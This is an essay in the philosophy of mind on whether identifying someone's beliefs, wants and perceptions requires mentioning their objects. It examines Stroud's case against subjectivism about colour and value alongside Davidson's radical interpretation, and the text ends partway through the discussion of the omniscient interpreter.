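# Identifying beliefs, wants and perceptions by what they are about

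## What attitudes and their objects are

In the philosophy of mind, an attitude is a mental state directed at something, such as a belief that the shop is shut, a wish for a longer summer, a fear of dogs, or disapproval of a murder. People ascribe attitudes to one another constantly, mostly without noticing, and rely on them to predict what others will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party. Anyone who knows both things will expect him to stay away. To predict this, we need to know what Jay wants and believes, and we describe both by talking about Sally and the party.

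Barry Stroud, a Canadian philosopher who taught at Berkeley, built an argument on this ordinary practice. In *The Study of Human Nature and the Subjectivity of Value* (1988), he argued that nobody can recognise that people have beliefs about colours, or about good and bad, without taking some things to be coloured, or to be good or bad. He developed the case of colour at length in his book *The Quest for Reality* (2000). If he is right, there is a problem for what he calls subjectivism, the very common view that people have beliefs about colours and values, or experiences of them, while the world itself contains neither. Assessing the argument requires some distinctions, which examples about the weather can illustrate.

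### Two wants at one window

Ruth and Piet are at a window, watching the clouds. The temperature is close to freezing and nothing has fallen yet. Ruth wants rain and Piet wants snow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the strength of a desire as how much it influences what a person does. For example, someone who wants to lose weight, but wants ice cream more, will probably eat the ice cream. Suppose that Ruth's and Piet's wants are equally strong in this sense, so that each would give up an evening out, and no more, to get their way. Suppose too that the two wants feel the same, a mild restlessness that lifts whenever the clouds darken.

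Ruth and Piet have different wants, and not just because they are different people. If Ruth stopped wanting rain and came to want snow, she would have a different want, though it might be just as strong and feel the same. The obvious way to explain the difference is to say what she wanted before and what she wants now. This is a good explanation, and it distinguishes the two wants by referring to the weather.

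To *individuate* a mental state is to settle what makes it this one and not another. Ruth's want and Piet's differ in their *objects*, where the object of an attitude is what someone believes, wants or sees, whether or not it exists or is so. This is a technical use of "object". Rain is the object of Ruth's want even if the sky clears and no rain comes, and an object in this sense need not be a thing one could bump into. Thomas Nagel, in the London Review of Books' *The Quest for Reality*, a 2001 review of Stroud's book, explains the "intentional object" of a perception as what the perception appears to be of. (How a state can have an object that does not exist is a puzzle in its own right.)

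The *content* of an attitude is how the attitude represents things as being. In English, a "that" clause usually expresses it. The object and content of a belief are much the same. Ruth believes that it will rain. That is both what she believes and how her belief represents the weather. On the view that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, both are a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence has in common with its translations into other languages. The object and content of seeing differ more clearly. If Piet looks at a puddle and it looks frozen to him, the object is the puddle and the content is that it is frozen.

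Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth wants rain or wants that it should rain. Propositionalists hold that every attitude that is about something has a proposition as its object. Paul Thagard, an opponent discussed in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, thinks that hungry animals desire food, not that they should have food, because many of them cannot represent the relations involved in the longer version. He thinks that people, too, usually desire things in this way. Both sides can describe the scene at the window, but only by mentioning rain.

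A *nonpsychological fact* is a fact that does not consist in anyone's being in a mental state. That grass is green and that rain is falling on the roof are nonpsychological facts, while that Ruth wants rain is a psychological one. "Fact" has a thin sense here, so to accept that there are facts, one need only accept that what is true depends on what the world is like.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, holds that to have an attitude is to live in a certain way, with a certain broad pattern of action and reaction. For a narrow attitude, such as wanting a plum rather than a peach, most of the pattern consists of what the person would do in situations that mostly never arise. On this view, Ruth's want for rain differs from Piet's want for snow in how each would react to the weather. Ruth would cheer at raindrops on the window and groan at snowflakes, and Piet would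 do the reverse. This is a real alternative to picturing a want as something with a label inside it. It doesn't obviously let us leave out what the wants are about, though, because we still sort the reactions into the right pattern by saying which of them are reactions to rain.

A single piece of behaviour shows very little about what a person believes or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives the standard example: a person who believes that it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. If her other beliefs and desires were different, the same belief would lead to quite different behaviour.

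### The kind of attitude and the direction of fit

Reports of attitudes share a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as "S A that P", where S is the person, A the attitude and P a sentence for the proposition. Ruth and Piet differ in P. Ruth wants it to rain, and her neighbour, who has cut hay lying in the field, fears that it will, so those two differ in A. Even a good theory of what makes wanting different from fearing would not explain what separates Ruth from Piet.

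The line between A and P is not always easy to draw. Milona (2021) discusses a dispute of this sort about emotions. Perceptualists distinguish kinds of emotion by their evaluative content, so the neighbour's fear would represent the rain as a threat. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni put the evaluation into the attitude instead. On their view, the neighbour's fear would have only the rain as its object, and the evaluation would lie in the fearing. The dispute matters for disapproval, where badness could be part of what a person thinks or of how he thinks it.

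Beliefs and wants differ most clearly in what philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle among others, call *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a want sets a condition that the world is supposed to meet. Suppose Ruth believes that it will rain and wants it to, but it snows instead. Her belief was false, so she ought to drop it. Her want is unsatisfied but not mistaken, and she can keep it.

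Wants cannot be false, but they can still be related to facts outside the mind. Rain would both make Ruth's belief true and satisfy her want, so a person reporting either attitude has to say that it is about rain.

### What a report implies, and which words it needs

"Ruth sees that it is raining" cannot be true unless it is raining. If it is dry and the drops on her window come from a window cleaner one floor up, Ruth only thinks she sees that it is raining. Verbs like this are called *factive*, and "knows" is another. Stroud relies on the factive use of "sees" in a later paper, *Perceptual Knowledge and the Primacy of Judgment* (2015), where he argues that people can have knowledge of an independent world only if they can perceive that something is so and thereby know it. "Believes", "wants" and "fears" are not factive. Ruth can believe that it is raining when it is not, and she can want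 rain whether or not any is coming.

Anyone who says that Ruth sees that it is raining is committed to its raining, but only because of the verb "sees". Someone who wants to avoid that commitment can say "it looks to Ruth as if it is raining" or "Ruth believes that it is raining" instead. The example therefore doesn't show that ascribing attitudes in general commits people to facts. If it does so in some more interesting way, the commitment must remain even when the speaker uses "looks" or "believes".

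The wording of attitude reports also matters. The philosopher Stephen Stich says his students sometimes refer to one of his beliefs as "Stich's favorite belief". If asked what that belief is, they would say it is the belief that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta. The nickname refers to the belief without revealing what Stich believes. To reveal that, the students need the "that" clause, which mentions a city and a country.

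Replacing one name with another name for the same place is safe in a plain statement about the weather, but it can go wrong in a report of belief. Upper Volta became Burkina Faso in 1984, so if it is raining in Upper Volta, it is raining in Burkina Faso. Yet a student who learned from an old atlas may believe that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta and sincerely deny that it is the capital of Burkina Faso. The usual explanation, which comes from Frege, is that a "that" clause conveys how the person thinks of the place as well as which place it is. Some philosophers reply that the report with the new name is still true and only misleading. On the more common view, identifying the right place or thing is not enough to say what someone believes. The same goes for wants. If Ruth hopes for rain, and that rain will ruin her neighbour's hay, it does not follow that she wants the thing that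 will ruin his hay.

### Three theses about what an attitude presupposes

Does saying that Ruth wants rain presuppose facts about the weather? This question could be about the words a speaker needs to describe her, what the speaker has to believe, or what the world has to be like. An argument can easily start with one of these and end with another, so it helps to have a separate thesis for each.

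The *specification thesis*, which concerns words and understanding them, holds that saying which attitude someone has requires saying what its object is, ultimately in nonpsychological terms. The word "ultimately" allows for attitudes towards other attitudes. If Piet hopes that Ruth believes that it will snow, his hope is about a belief, and that belief is about snow. Wanting a headache to stop is a harder case, since it is not clear that a headache is about anything further. Stroud, in a passage that Nagel quotes, holds that people identify one another's thoughts and perceptions in ways "as rich and complex as our conception of the nonpsychological world" at which those states are directed. His reasons go beyond examples like the window.

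According to the *commitment thesis*, someone who ascribes attitudes about a kind of fact must believe that some facts of that kind obtain. Anyone who recognises Ruth's want, for example, must believe that it sometimes rains, but need not believe that it is raining now or share any particular opinion of hers. Stroud proposes the thesis for colours and for values. He argues that we cannot understand others as having opinions about good and bad "without ourselves sometimes recognizing the goodness or badness of certain things".

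The *dependence thesis* is that a state's content depends on what the thinker's surroundings are or were actually like. On this thesis, Ruth's want is for rain partly because of what fell from the sky where she learned to think about it. An inwardly identical woman who grew up where some other liquid fell would want something else. The opinions of the person describing Ruth make no difference to what she wants.

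Several of Stroud's critics accept something close to the specification thesis but nothing stronger. Nagel agrees that when a lemon looks yellow to someone, nobody can correctly describe that state without talking about colour as a property that would belong to physical objects, if it belonged to anything. But he is not persuaded that people who describe it this way must believe that anything is coloured. Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, develops this doubt in his review of *The Quest for Reality*. He suggests that a person who thinks nothing has any colour can still say which property yellow is by calling it the colour that lemons appear to have.

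Someone can say in nonpsychological words what another person wants without believing that any such thing exists. Suppose Ilse has lived all her life in an underground station and thinks rain is an invention of old novels. When she hears about Ruth, she says, correctly, that Ruth wants water to fall in drops from the clouds. A defender of the commitment thesis can answer that Ilse does believe in water and in things that fall, and has built her idea of rain from these, whereas an idea of colour, as Stroud maintains, can't be built from colourless parts. That may be a good answer, but it is a further argument about how people come to understand such words, and is not part of the specification thesis.

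Stroud accepts that ascribing attitudes commits people to beliefs about the world, but he does not infer that those beliefs are true. Even if everyone who ascribes wants for rain must believe that it sometimes rains, it does not follow that any rain has ever fallen, because everyone could be wrong. Stroud makes the point against Donald Davidson, who started from similar claims about interpreting other people and concluded that most of our beliefs must be true. For Stroud, the conditions of interpretation are conditions on something that people do, and a belief that people cannot manage without may still be false. Nagel reports that Stroud compares this with a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. Nobody can consistently assert "I believe it is raining but it isn't", yet there is nothing inconsistent in a person's believing that it is raining when it isn't. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews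 finds the same restraint in Stroud's later book on necessity and value, *Engagement and Metaphysical Dissatisfaction*, where he does not infer that values are real from the fact that people cannot do without value judgements.

Davidson's conclusion also differs somewhat from the dependence thesis, because he requires most beliefs to be true. The dependence thesis requires only that the surroundings help determine what the beliefs are about. A woman whose thoughts are about rain because of real rain could still be wrong about most of its properties.

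An attitude can depend on a past event without committing the person who reports it to the belief that the event happened. Suppose that Ruth could not have wanted rain unless rain had fallen somewhere in her past. Ilse correctly reports that Ruth wants rain, but her report is correct only because of showers that she thinks never happened.

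## Stroud's case that an attitude is identified by its object

Stroud arrives at the specification thesis by asking what a subjectivist has to be able to think. His model subjectivist is David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who asked his readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact they call vice. Hume predicted that they would find the murderer's motives and thoughts, but no vice until they looked into themselves and noticed a feeling of disapproval. He said much the same about colours, sounds and the necessity that seems to tie a cause to its effect. Later subjectivists, as Stroud describes them, disagree about what people are doing when they call an act vicious. Some think the speaker is reporting a feeling, and others think the speaker is expressing one, as with a cheer or a sigh. All agree that no fact about the world makes the act good or bad.

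### What a subjectivist has to believe

Describing the world without mentioning colour or value does not make someone a subjectivist. Stroud says that he could think about the sizes of the objects in his house without mentioning where he got them or what they cost, and it would not follow that they had no origin or cost. A physicist could likewise describe every movement of matter in a killing without saying whether it was a vicious murder. Nagel makes a similar point in the London Review of Books: physicists describe certain properties of a lemon, but physics does not include the claim that a lemon has no others. Subjectivists therefore have to go further and deny that anything is coloured, or that anything is good or bad. They also have to accept that people see colours and have opinions about good and bad, because otherwise there would be nothing to be a subjectivist about.

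People often support the denial with what Stroud calls an *unmasking explanation*, which explains why people believe or perceive something without supposing that it is so. For example, we can explain why people think that lemons are yellow by describing how a lemon's skin reflects light, how the light affects the eye and how the eye affects the brain, without mentioning that lemons are yellow. Nagel points out that shape is different, because a lemon's ovoid shape helps to explain the pattern of light that reaches the eye. The test behind such explanations is that we should count as real whatever we must mention to explain what happens, including what people think, and nothing else. Stroud finds it very implausible that anyone could establish subjectivism by this method alone. He thinks it works best for someone who, like Hume, already has a sparse picture of the world.

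Stroud's main objection rests on the point that an unmasker who wants to explain why people believe that lemons are yellow must first accept that they believe it. Byrne, who rejects much else in *The Quest for Reality*, calls this an excellent point, because the unmasker must already have accepted that the world contains people's perceptions of colour. The unmasker therefore has to recognise these as perceptions of colour while holding that nothing has any colour, and Stroud asks whether anyone can do both.

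One could avoid the difficulty by denying that people have any perceptions of colour or beliefs about it. Byrne notes that Stroud's argument does not apply to someone who denies this, but that person has no such perceptions or beliefs left to unmask. Stroud (1996), in *Barry Stroud on Defining Naturalism*, an extract from his paper "The Charm of Naturalism", describes a similar pressure on philosophers who want to study human beings as part of nature. If they keep to a restrictive idea of what nature includes, they are tempted to distort or deny the things about human beings that they set out to explain.

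Stroud thinks the restrictive starting point comes from a wish for completely general explanations. Hume could have said that people come to believe that one thing causes another when they come across one thing causing another. Even if true, this would not explain what causing is, which Hume wanted to know. Likewise, someone who wants to understand what it is to think anything good or bad will not be satisfied with the answer that people notice which things are bad. Such a person tries to describe evaluative thought using only non-evaluative facts, and attributes to us whatever those facts leave out.

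### The argument in steps

Stroud does not number his premises. In the lectures he says that he has tried to make his case plausible and not to prove it, and Byrne reports that in the book he claims "a very strong case" but no "conclusive proof". The steps that lead to the specification thesis are roughly these:

1. People have perceptions of green and beliefs that things are green, and they disapprove of some acts. Subjectivists accept this.
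2. To recognise one of these states, a person must understand it as a state of that kind and not of some other kind. She must take it as a perception of green, say, and not of yellow.
3. Nobody can tell what kind of state it is merely from its occurring or from how it feels.
4. So she needs something further, and what she needs is the object: what the perception is a perception of, or what the person believes.
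5. She must be able to say what that object is without relying on the fact that people perceive it or judge it to be there.
6. If the object is a colour or a value, she cannot put together the idea of it from ideas of things that are neither.
7. So, to say which of these attitudes someone has, she must speak of colours or values themselves, as features that things in the world would have.

The fifth step, perhaps the least obvious, is Stroud's reply to philosophers who hold that the truth of judgements about colour just consists in people's agreeing on them. He replies that if people agree, there must be something they agree about. Suppose we ask what verdict twelve jurors reached and are told only that it was the one they all agreed on. We have learned nothing about the verdict, and if there really is no more to say, they did not reach one. Explaining "yellow" as "what people agree in judging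 to be yellow" has the same problem. Stroud similarly objects to defining greenness as a power to produce perceptions of green, since we would still need to know which perceptions those are.

At the seventh step, the argument does not yet require anyone to believe that anything is green. To establish that requirement, Stroud adds a claim, close to one of Davidson's, about how we connect other people's thoughts with what we take to be the facts around them.

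### Learning what green is by seeing it

The easiest reply for a subjectivist is that each of us knows what it is to see green from having seen it ourselves. We can then say that other people have the same kind of perception when they look at grass, and that green is the feature they believe the grass has. None of this requires us to say that the grass is green.

Stroud thinks nobody could learn it that way, because someone can have a perception without understanding what kind of perception it is. A girl who sees a lawn for the first time has a perception of green. It is also a perception of something large and flat, and perhaps, to use Stroud's own example, a remarkable event. Merely having this perception gives her no reason to class it as one of these rather than another. The next day she sees a green bottle and a field of yellow rapeseed. The bottle is like the lawn in colour, while the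 field is like it in size and in being outdoors. Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in countless others, so whether she has had the same kind of perception again depends on which respects count, and nothing about the first perception settles that.

One might object that nature settles which things count as alike. A baby who loses interest after seeing several green squares and perks up at a red one is treating the green squares as alike before she understands anything about them. I think Stroud could accept this. A vending machine also treats some coins as alike without understanding what a coin is, whereas Stroud is asking what someone must grasp to recognise a perception as a perception of green. Besides, when we say which likeness the baby responded to, we say something about the squares.

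Stroud's argument is less convincing about what else the girl at the lawn would need. He concludes that a thought must have some surroundings to be about a perception of green rather than something else. "Surroundings" could mean the grass and the bottles, but it could also mean the rest of her experience. Perhaps a woman who has seen many colours knows green by its place among them, closer to blue than to red, in which case she would need nothing outside the mind. Stroud might answer that she can order her perceptions this way only if she already compares them by colour and not by size or brightness, so the problem of which respects count comes back.

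Stroud bases his further claim, that we must look to the grass itself, mostly on what people do in everyday life. They use the greenness of grass, which anyone can see, to work out what others perceive. He concludes only that if this is how we do it, and we have no other way, then we cannot think of the world as the subjectivist requires. He also admits that he states his reasons against the traditional theory without developing them. Philosophers with a richer view of experience, on which seeing grass already presents something as green, will say that we do have another way.

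The argument is stronger for disapproval. Hume called the feeling that vice arouses "uneasy", but a bad oyster also gives people an uneasy feeling, and nobody thinks the oyster vicious. On Stroud's account, a feeling is disapproval only if it involves the thought that something is bad, which is the thought the subjectivist promised to explain. Pleasant feelings can work the same way. Someone can be pleased that justice has been done only if they think it has been done.

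One could resist this by moving the evaluation out of the thought and into the attitude, as Deonna and Teroni do for emotions. A man who disapproves of a murder then need not have the separate thought that it was bad, and the object of his disapproval is only the murder. That object would still distinguish his disapproval of the murder from his disapproval of a lie, but not from his being sickened by the murder. To draw that second distinction, Stroud would have to argue that we cannot understand disapproval without the idea of badness. He may well be right, but then the object alone does not identify the man's state.

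### Building the idea of colour from something else

People believe in ghosts and angels, and someone who does not share those beliefs can still report them. Philosophers traditionally explained this by saying that our ideas of such things are compounds. The idea of a centaur, for example, combines the body of a horse with the head of a man, so we can understand it from our familiarity with horses and men without thinking that there are any centaurs. A subjectivist might hope to treat colour in the same way, as a feature that nothing has but that we can think of by combining other ideas.

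Stroud doubts this explanation even for centaurs, and he points out that anyone who accepts it still relies on there being horses' bodies and men's heads, or simpler things, in the world. He thinks the explanation is hopeless for colour. We can perhaps think of orange as a mixture of red and yellow, but red and yellow are colours too. He thinks we cannot get the idea of colour by combining ideas of things that are not colours.

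Stroud makes the same claim about value. We might explain "cruel" partly in terms of "bad", but eventually we will need some evaluative word that we cannot explain in other terms. He thinks this is one of the few things most modern moral philosophers agree on. They usually mean a point about definition that they associate with Moore, that "good" cannot be defined in purely nonevaluative terms. Stroud wants to draw a stronger conclusion, that a person with only nonevaluative ideas cannot even recognise that other people are evaluating things.

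For colour, Stroud mostly asserts that the idea can't be broken down into simpler ideas of another kind, but J. J. C. Smart and David Armstrong held that we can understand colours through how people sort things, and that we can describe the sorting without mentioning colour. Suppose a woman sorts buttons of the same size and shape into jars, and someone writes down which jar she puts each one in. The record would mention only buttons and jars, and a man who had never seen any colours could learn from it to predict where the next button would go.

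It is harder to accept that he would then know what the woman believes about the buttons. She might be sorting them by colour, or by which factory she thinks dyed them. If each factory uses one dye, the jars will fill up the same way either way. More trays might separate the two possibilities. Smart and Armstrong could keep adding to the record, and they would say that once it is complete there is nothing left to know. Stroud would say that the man still doesn't understand what she takes the buttons to be like. Neither side seems to have a decisive argument, so a subjectivist willing to follow Smart and Armstrong can reject the sixth step.

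Most of Stroud's critics don't try to build the idea of yellow from ideas that don't involve colour. Byrne, for example, suggests that yellow is "the colour that lemons appear to have", which identifies yellow using lemons and the general idea of colour.

### Attitudes about other attitudes

The specification thesis is about attitudes in general, not just those about colour and value, and many attitudes are about other people's states of mind. Suppose Mira wants her friend Tomas to be happy. If she wants him to be pleased that his daughter has recovered from an illness, we have to mention the recovery to say what she wants, and the recovery is not a psychological fact. But if Tomas has been gloomy for weeks about nothing in particular, and Mira just wants the gloom to lift, we can say what she wants without mentioning anything beyond his mood.

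Wanting a headache to stop raises the same problem. We may mention the person's head or the noise that caused the headache, but these help us locate the pain and are not what it represents. Stroud treats pain and colour differently. Nagel reports Stroud's example of a thumbscrew, which is painful only in the sense that it causes pain when someone applies it to a thumb. But a lemon looks to be yellow, just as it looks to be ovoid, rather than merely causing a yellow sensation.

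So it seems too strong to hold that a correct description of any attitude must end in something nonpsychological, since some descriptions can end in a pain or a mood. It is much less plausible that they could be circular. Suppose two friends are going to dinner, and each wants to eat wherever the other wants to eat. We can say what each of them wants, but if neither has any other preference, there is no restaurant that either of them wants to go to.

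The friends show why Stroud insists that we must be able to identify what people judge apart from their judging it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a belief that something is a certain way is true if and only if it is that way. Suppose that to believe a lemon is yellow were only to believe that other people believe it is yellow, and that the same held for each of them. To find out whether one person's belief was true, we would have to find out what the others believed, then what they thought other people believed, and so on, without ever reaching anything about the lemon.

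A subjectivist could try to use the exceptions to argue that values are like pains, and that we can say what someone thinks about a murder by describing only their feeling. The subjectivist would then have to distinguish the feeling of disapproval from ordinary queasiness without mentioning badness. I don't know of an easy way to do this, and the comparison with pain looks worse still for colour, since even Nagel accepts what Stroud says about the lemon. The exceptions therefore limit the general thesis more than they help the subjectivist.

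### Describing a state and making it what it is

Even if we have to mention an object to say which attitude someone has, the object may not be what makes it that attitude. For more than a century, the standard for the kilogram was a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Saying that a parcel weighed two kilos compared it indirectly with that cylinder, but the cylinder did not make the parcel heavy. A sunburn, by contrast, has to come from the sun, so a burn from a lamp is not a sunburn even if it looks and feels the same.

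It isn't obvious which of these an attitude is more like. Schwitzgebel's account puts it closer to the parcel. On that account, Ruth's pattern of actions and reactions would make her want the want that it is, and we mention rain to describe the pattern. But her want would be a different one if it were for snow, which suggests that being about rain is part of what it is. Even so, it could be about rain in a world where no rain had ever fallen, unless there is some further reason why it could not, and the comparison between rain and snow doesn't provide one.

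Stroud is usually talking about what we have to do to understand other people. But when he says that a feeling is disapproval only if it involves the thought that something is bad, he is talking about what disapproval is, and the oyster example supports that claim. He has no comparable argument that perceptions of green depend on there being green things, and by his own standards he should not infer this from our need to mention green. He objects to Berkeley for inferring that something cannot be so from the fact that we cannot do something. As Stroud presents him, Berkeley thought that we cannot conceive of an object without perceiving it, and concluded that no object could exist unperceived.

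In *Stroud's Quest for Reality*, Brewer (2004) thinks this makes the end of Stroud's argument about colour unstable. He agrees that we identify perceptions of colour by identifying colours in some way, but argues that what follows depends on how we do so. Depending on the answer, Stroud either concludes too much when he says the unmasker's strategy defeats itself, or is too cautious when he declines to draw any conclusion about whether colours are real.

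The parcel and the sunburn suggest one way to fill this in. If we mention green only to describe people's perceptions, as we mentioned the cylinder only to describe the parcel, an unmasker can do so too and still deny that anything is green. If instead a perception is of green only because there are green things, as a burn is a sunburn only because the sun caused it, then the fact that people perceive green shows that there are green things, and it is hard to see why Stroud should hesitate to say so. To keep both his conclusion and his caution, he needs a claim about us, namely that we could not understand what green is without believing that some things are green, whether or not any are.

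## What someone who ascribes attitudes must believe about the world

Stroud's support for that claim about us comes largely from Davidson, who asked how one person could find out what another thinks from only the other's behaviour and surroundings. Davidson called this *radical interpretation*. The interpreter has no dictionary and doesn't know in advance what the speaker believes. Few people are ever in that position, but imagining it helps show what we rely on to understand each other in ordinary life. Stroud thinks we rely on our own beliefs about the world, and that we need some beliefs about colour to understand other people's beliefs about colour.

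### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The interpreter has to find out what Kurt believes and what his sentences mean at the same time. She could learn what he believes from the sentences he accepts if she knew what they meant, and she could work out what they mean if she knew what he believed, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson starts from the fact that she can often tell that Kurt holds a sentence true before she knows what it means.

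The interpreter begins by recording which sentences Kurt holds true, and in what circumstances. Davidson's example is the German sentence "Es regnet". Suppose Kurt accepts it on Saturday, when rain is falling near him, and rejects it on Sunday, when the sky is clear. The interpreter collects more cases, from Kurt and from his neighbours. She assumes that they are mostly right about their surroundings and that their beliefs are mostly coherent. On that basis she takes someone who accepts "Es regnet" to believe that it is raining where he is. She assigns contents to other sentences in the same way, looks for words that recur, and predicts what Kurt will say about sentences he hasn't met yet. When a prediction fails, or her assignments attribute an absurd belief to Kurt, she revises them.

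The assumption that Kurt is mostly right is called the *principle of charity*. If Kurt were as likely to be wrong about the weather as right, his accepting "Es regnet" in the rain would be poor evidence of what the sentence means. The sentence could mean that it is snowing, and Kurt could be mistaken. The interpreter also has only her own view of the weather to go by, so she can count Kurt as right only when he agrees with her.

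Even a charitable interpreter has choices to make. In another of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyes and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word differently. You can weigh these possibilities only because you have your own opinion about which kind of boat it was.

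Kurt's acceptance of "Es regnet" has many causes, including the falling drops, the light that comes from them and the pattern it makes on his retinas. In later papers, Davidson introduced a second creature to settle which of these Kurt's belief is about, and called this *triangulation*. Suppose a child sees rain and makes a noise. Her father hears the noise and sees the rain, and each notices how the other reacts. They both react to the rain, but the father doesn't react to the pattern on the child's retinas, so the child's noise is about the rain. Their reactions can also differ, as when the child makes the same noise at a garden hose and her father shakes his head. Davidson thought that such differences allow for the idea of a mistake. He also thought that a creature with no history of such interactions would have no thoughts, and he accepted that this was true of Swampman, his imaginary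 creature that comes into existence fully formed.

The girl at the lawn could not tell from a single perception of green which similarities counted. Triangulation would help her, because other people's reactions could show her. But the father already treats one rain shower as similar to another, so triangulation better explains how a learner joins people who already have thoughts than how anybody came to have them. It also supports two different theses. One is the dependence thesis, which is true if the child's noise is about rain because she and her father have both reacted to real rain. The other, which is all Stroud needs, is that the father cannot say what his daughter is reacting to unless he believes it is raining.

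### A white wall under a blue light

An interpreter doesn't have to agree with every belief she ascribes. Stroud's example is a white wall with a blue light shining on it. Suppose Amina has set up the light, and Luis walks in without knowing about it. Amina concludes that Luis sees blue and believes that the wall is blue. She is right to ascribe this belief to him, even though she thinks it is false.

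Amina reaches this conclusion from her own beliefs that the wall is white, that the light is blue, that white things look blue in blue light, and that people usually take a wall to have the colour it looks to have. If she told Luis about the light, she would still think that he saw blue, but she would no longer think that he believed the wall was blue. If she thought that the wall was blue and the light ordinary, she would ascribe the same belief and count it as true. So Amina can ascribe a false belief about the wall to Luis because she takes other beliefs about colour to be true.

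Stroud thinks this is how we generally ascribe mistakes. We can make sense of someone believing something that seems obviously false to us only if we can explain how he went wrong, and the explanation will draw on other beliefs we share with him. Luis's mistake makes sense because he is right about so much else, such as where the wall is and what blue things usually look like.

Even if any one belief about colour could be false, it doesn't follow that they could all be false together. Gilbert Ryle observed that nobody could counterfeit coins in a country that had no coinage. But his comparison supports Stroud only up to a point, because every coin now in circulation could be counterfeit if someone had melted down all the genuine ones. Perhaps forgers could even copy a coin that the mint had designed but never struck. If beliefs about colour are like that, an interpreter might need only to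 know what it would be for something to be blue, without believing that anything is blue.

### Errors about a whole kind of fact

Davidson argues that an interpreter must share many beliefs with the people she interprets. Stroud wants to apply this to one kind of belief at a time, which is a much stronger claim. Yet he allows that whole areas of belief could differ, as long as enough agreement remained elsewhere for the interpreter to make sense of the difference.

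An atheist staying at a monastery can report the monks' beliefs about God in detail while thinking they are all false. She agrees with the monks about the bread, the weather and what it means when the bell rings, and this is enough for her to learn their language and follow their prayers. Someone who thinks that nothing has any colour could likewise agree with other people about the shapes, sizes and positions of things. Radical interpretation gives no reason why she could not then find them wrong about colour, as the atheist finds the monks wrong about God. Boghossian and Velleman (1989) argue that the grounds for charity are missing for colour concepts, and that, on the best interpretation, colour experience contains widespread error.

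Stroud would say that the atheist can describe the monks' beliefs in terms she applies to other things. She believes that people know things, make things and forgive each other, and the monks believe in someone who does all this without limit. He thinks that beliefs about colour can be described only in colour terms. So the commitment thesis for colour depends on this claim at least as much as on anything in Davidson. Anyone who follows Smart and Armstrong in rejecting the claim can ascribe beliefs about colour without believing that anything is coloured, as the atheist ascribes beliefs about God without believing in God.

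Someone can accept that the idea of colour is basic in this way without being committed to the view that anything is coloured. To establish that commitment, Stroud needs to show that we can understand a basic idea only if we believe that it applies to something.

### Understanding a belief without sharing any like it

In *The Quest for Reality*, Stroud argues for this connection by considering what it takes to understand a belief. To understand the belief that a lemon is yellow, we have to know under what conditions it would be correct to judge that the lemon is yellow. He thinks we can know this only if we are able to judge that things are yellow, even if we never do so.

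People can have the capacity to judge that something is so without believing that it is ever so. A doctor may be able to recognise smallpox and believe, correctly, that nobody has it any more. When a frightened patient thinks that he has caught it, she knows what he believes. She does still believe that people used to have smallpox. Byrne seems to have noticed that Stroud might settle for a belief about the past, because he adds "were?" in brackets when he states the requirement that the interpreter must believe some objects are yellow. In the lectures, Stroud sometimes says that an ascriber has to take certain things to be coloured, and sometimes only that she has to be "prepared to" ascribe colour to things. A subjectivist might be prepared to do so, in the sense that she could easily fall back into the habit, while holding that it would be a mistake.

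Someone who has lost a whole set of beliefs is a better test. Suppose Leah's family taught her that certain foods were unclean, in a sense that has nothing to do with dirt or disease. She now thinks that nothing is or ever was unclean in that sense. When her grandmother refuses a dish, Leah still knows at once what her grandmother believes about it, and can predict what her grandmother will say about dishes new to them both. Leah seems to understand her grandmother's beliefs as well as she did when she shared them.

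Stroud could reply that Leah still thinks some things are forbidden, or disgusting, or bad, and that she understands "unclean" through these ideas. That may be right, but then the example shows only that "unclean" is not a basic idea. We still have no argument that people who give up a basic idea would lose their understanding of it. Stroud can say at most that nobody has tried to give one up, since subjectivists about colour go on believing that grass is green whenever they look at it.

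A subjectivist could also try supposing that things are coloured without believing it. A reader of a detective novel knows that the butler believes the knife is in the lake, though she doesn't believe the story herself. She works this out from where the knife is in the story and what the butler could have seen, much as Amina worked out what Luis believed. The subjectivist could likewise treat talk of colour as a story in which grass is green and lemons are yellow, and use it to interpret everyone else. But the reader understands the novel because she believes there are real knives and lakes. The subjectivist would have to follow a story about something entirely new to her, told in terms that nothing outside the story could explain, and it's not obvious that anyone could.

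Future Based's *Is the question of the existence of colour a philosophical enterprise?* reports that Justin Broackes, another critic of Stroud, thinks a "quasi-understanding" of colour is enough, in ordinary situations, for ascribing colour perceptions to other people. The essay gives the example of a blind person who has learned that yellow is a way of reflecting light that produces certain sensations in those who can see. It replies that Stroud wants a deeper understanding for metaphysical purposes. This reply seems to concede too much. Stroud's argument starts from the ordinary fact that people have beliefs about colour, and if quasi-understanding is enough for someone to recognise that fact, she can begin the unmasking.

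Stroud's better reply is that quasi-understanding is borrowed. A hospital receptionist can tell a patient that the cardiologist thinks he has a prolonged QT interval without knowing what that is. Her report is correct because she took the words from someone who does know. A subjectivist could likewise take her colour words from people who believe that things are coloured. She can think they are all mistaken, because she borrows their grasp of the words, which they could have even if nothing had any colour. But if everyone became a subjectivist, there would be no believers left to borrow from. So some people could be subjectivists about colour, but not everyone could. This is odd, but it is less than Stroud set out to show.

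### From what people must believe to what is true

Davidson concluded that most of our beliefs must be true. The obvious objection is that Kurt and his interpreter might agree and both be wrong. Davidson answered by imagining an *omniscient interpreter*, who knows everything about the world, including what causes Kurt to accept each sentence. She works out what Kurt believes by the usual method, so she finds that he mostly agrees with her. Since everything she believes is true, most of what Kurt believes must be true as well.

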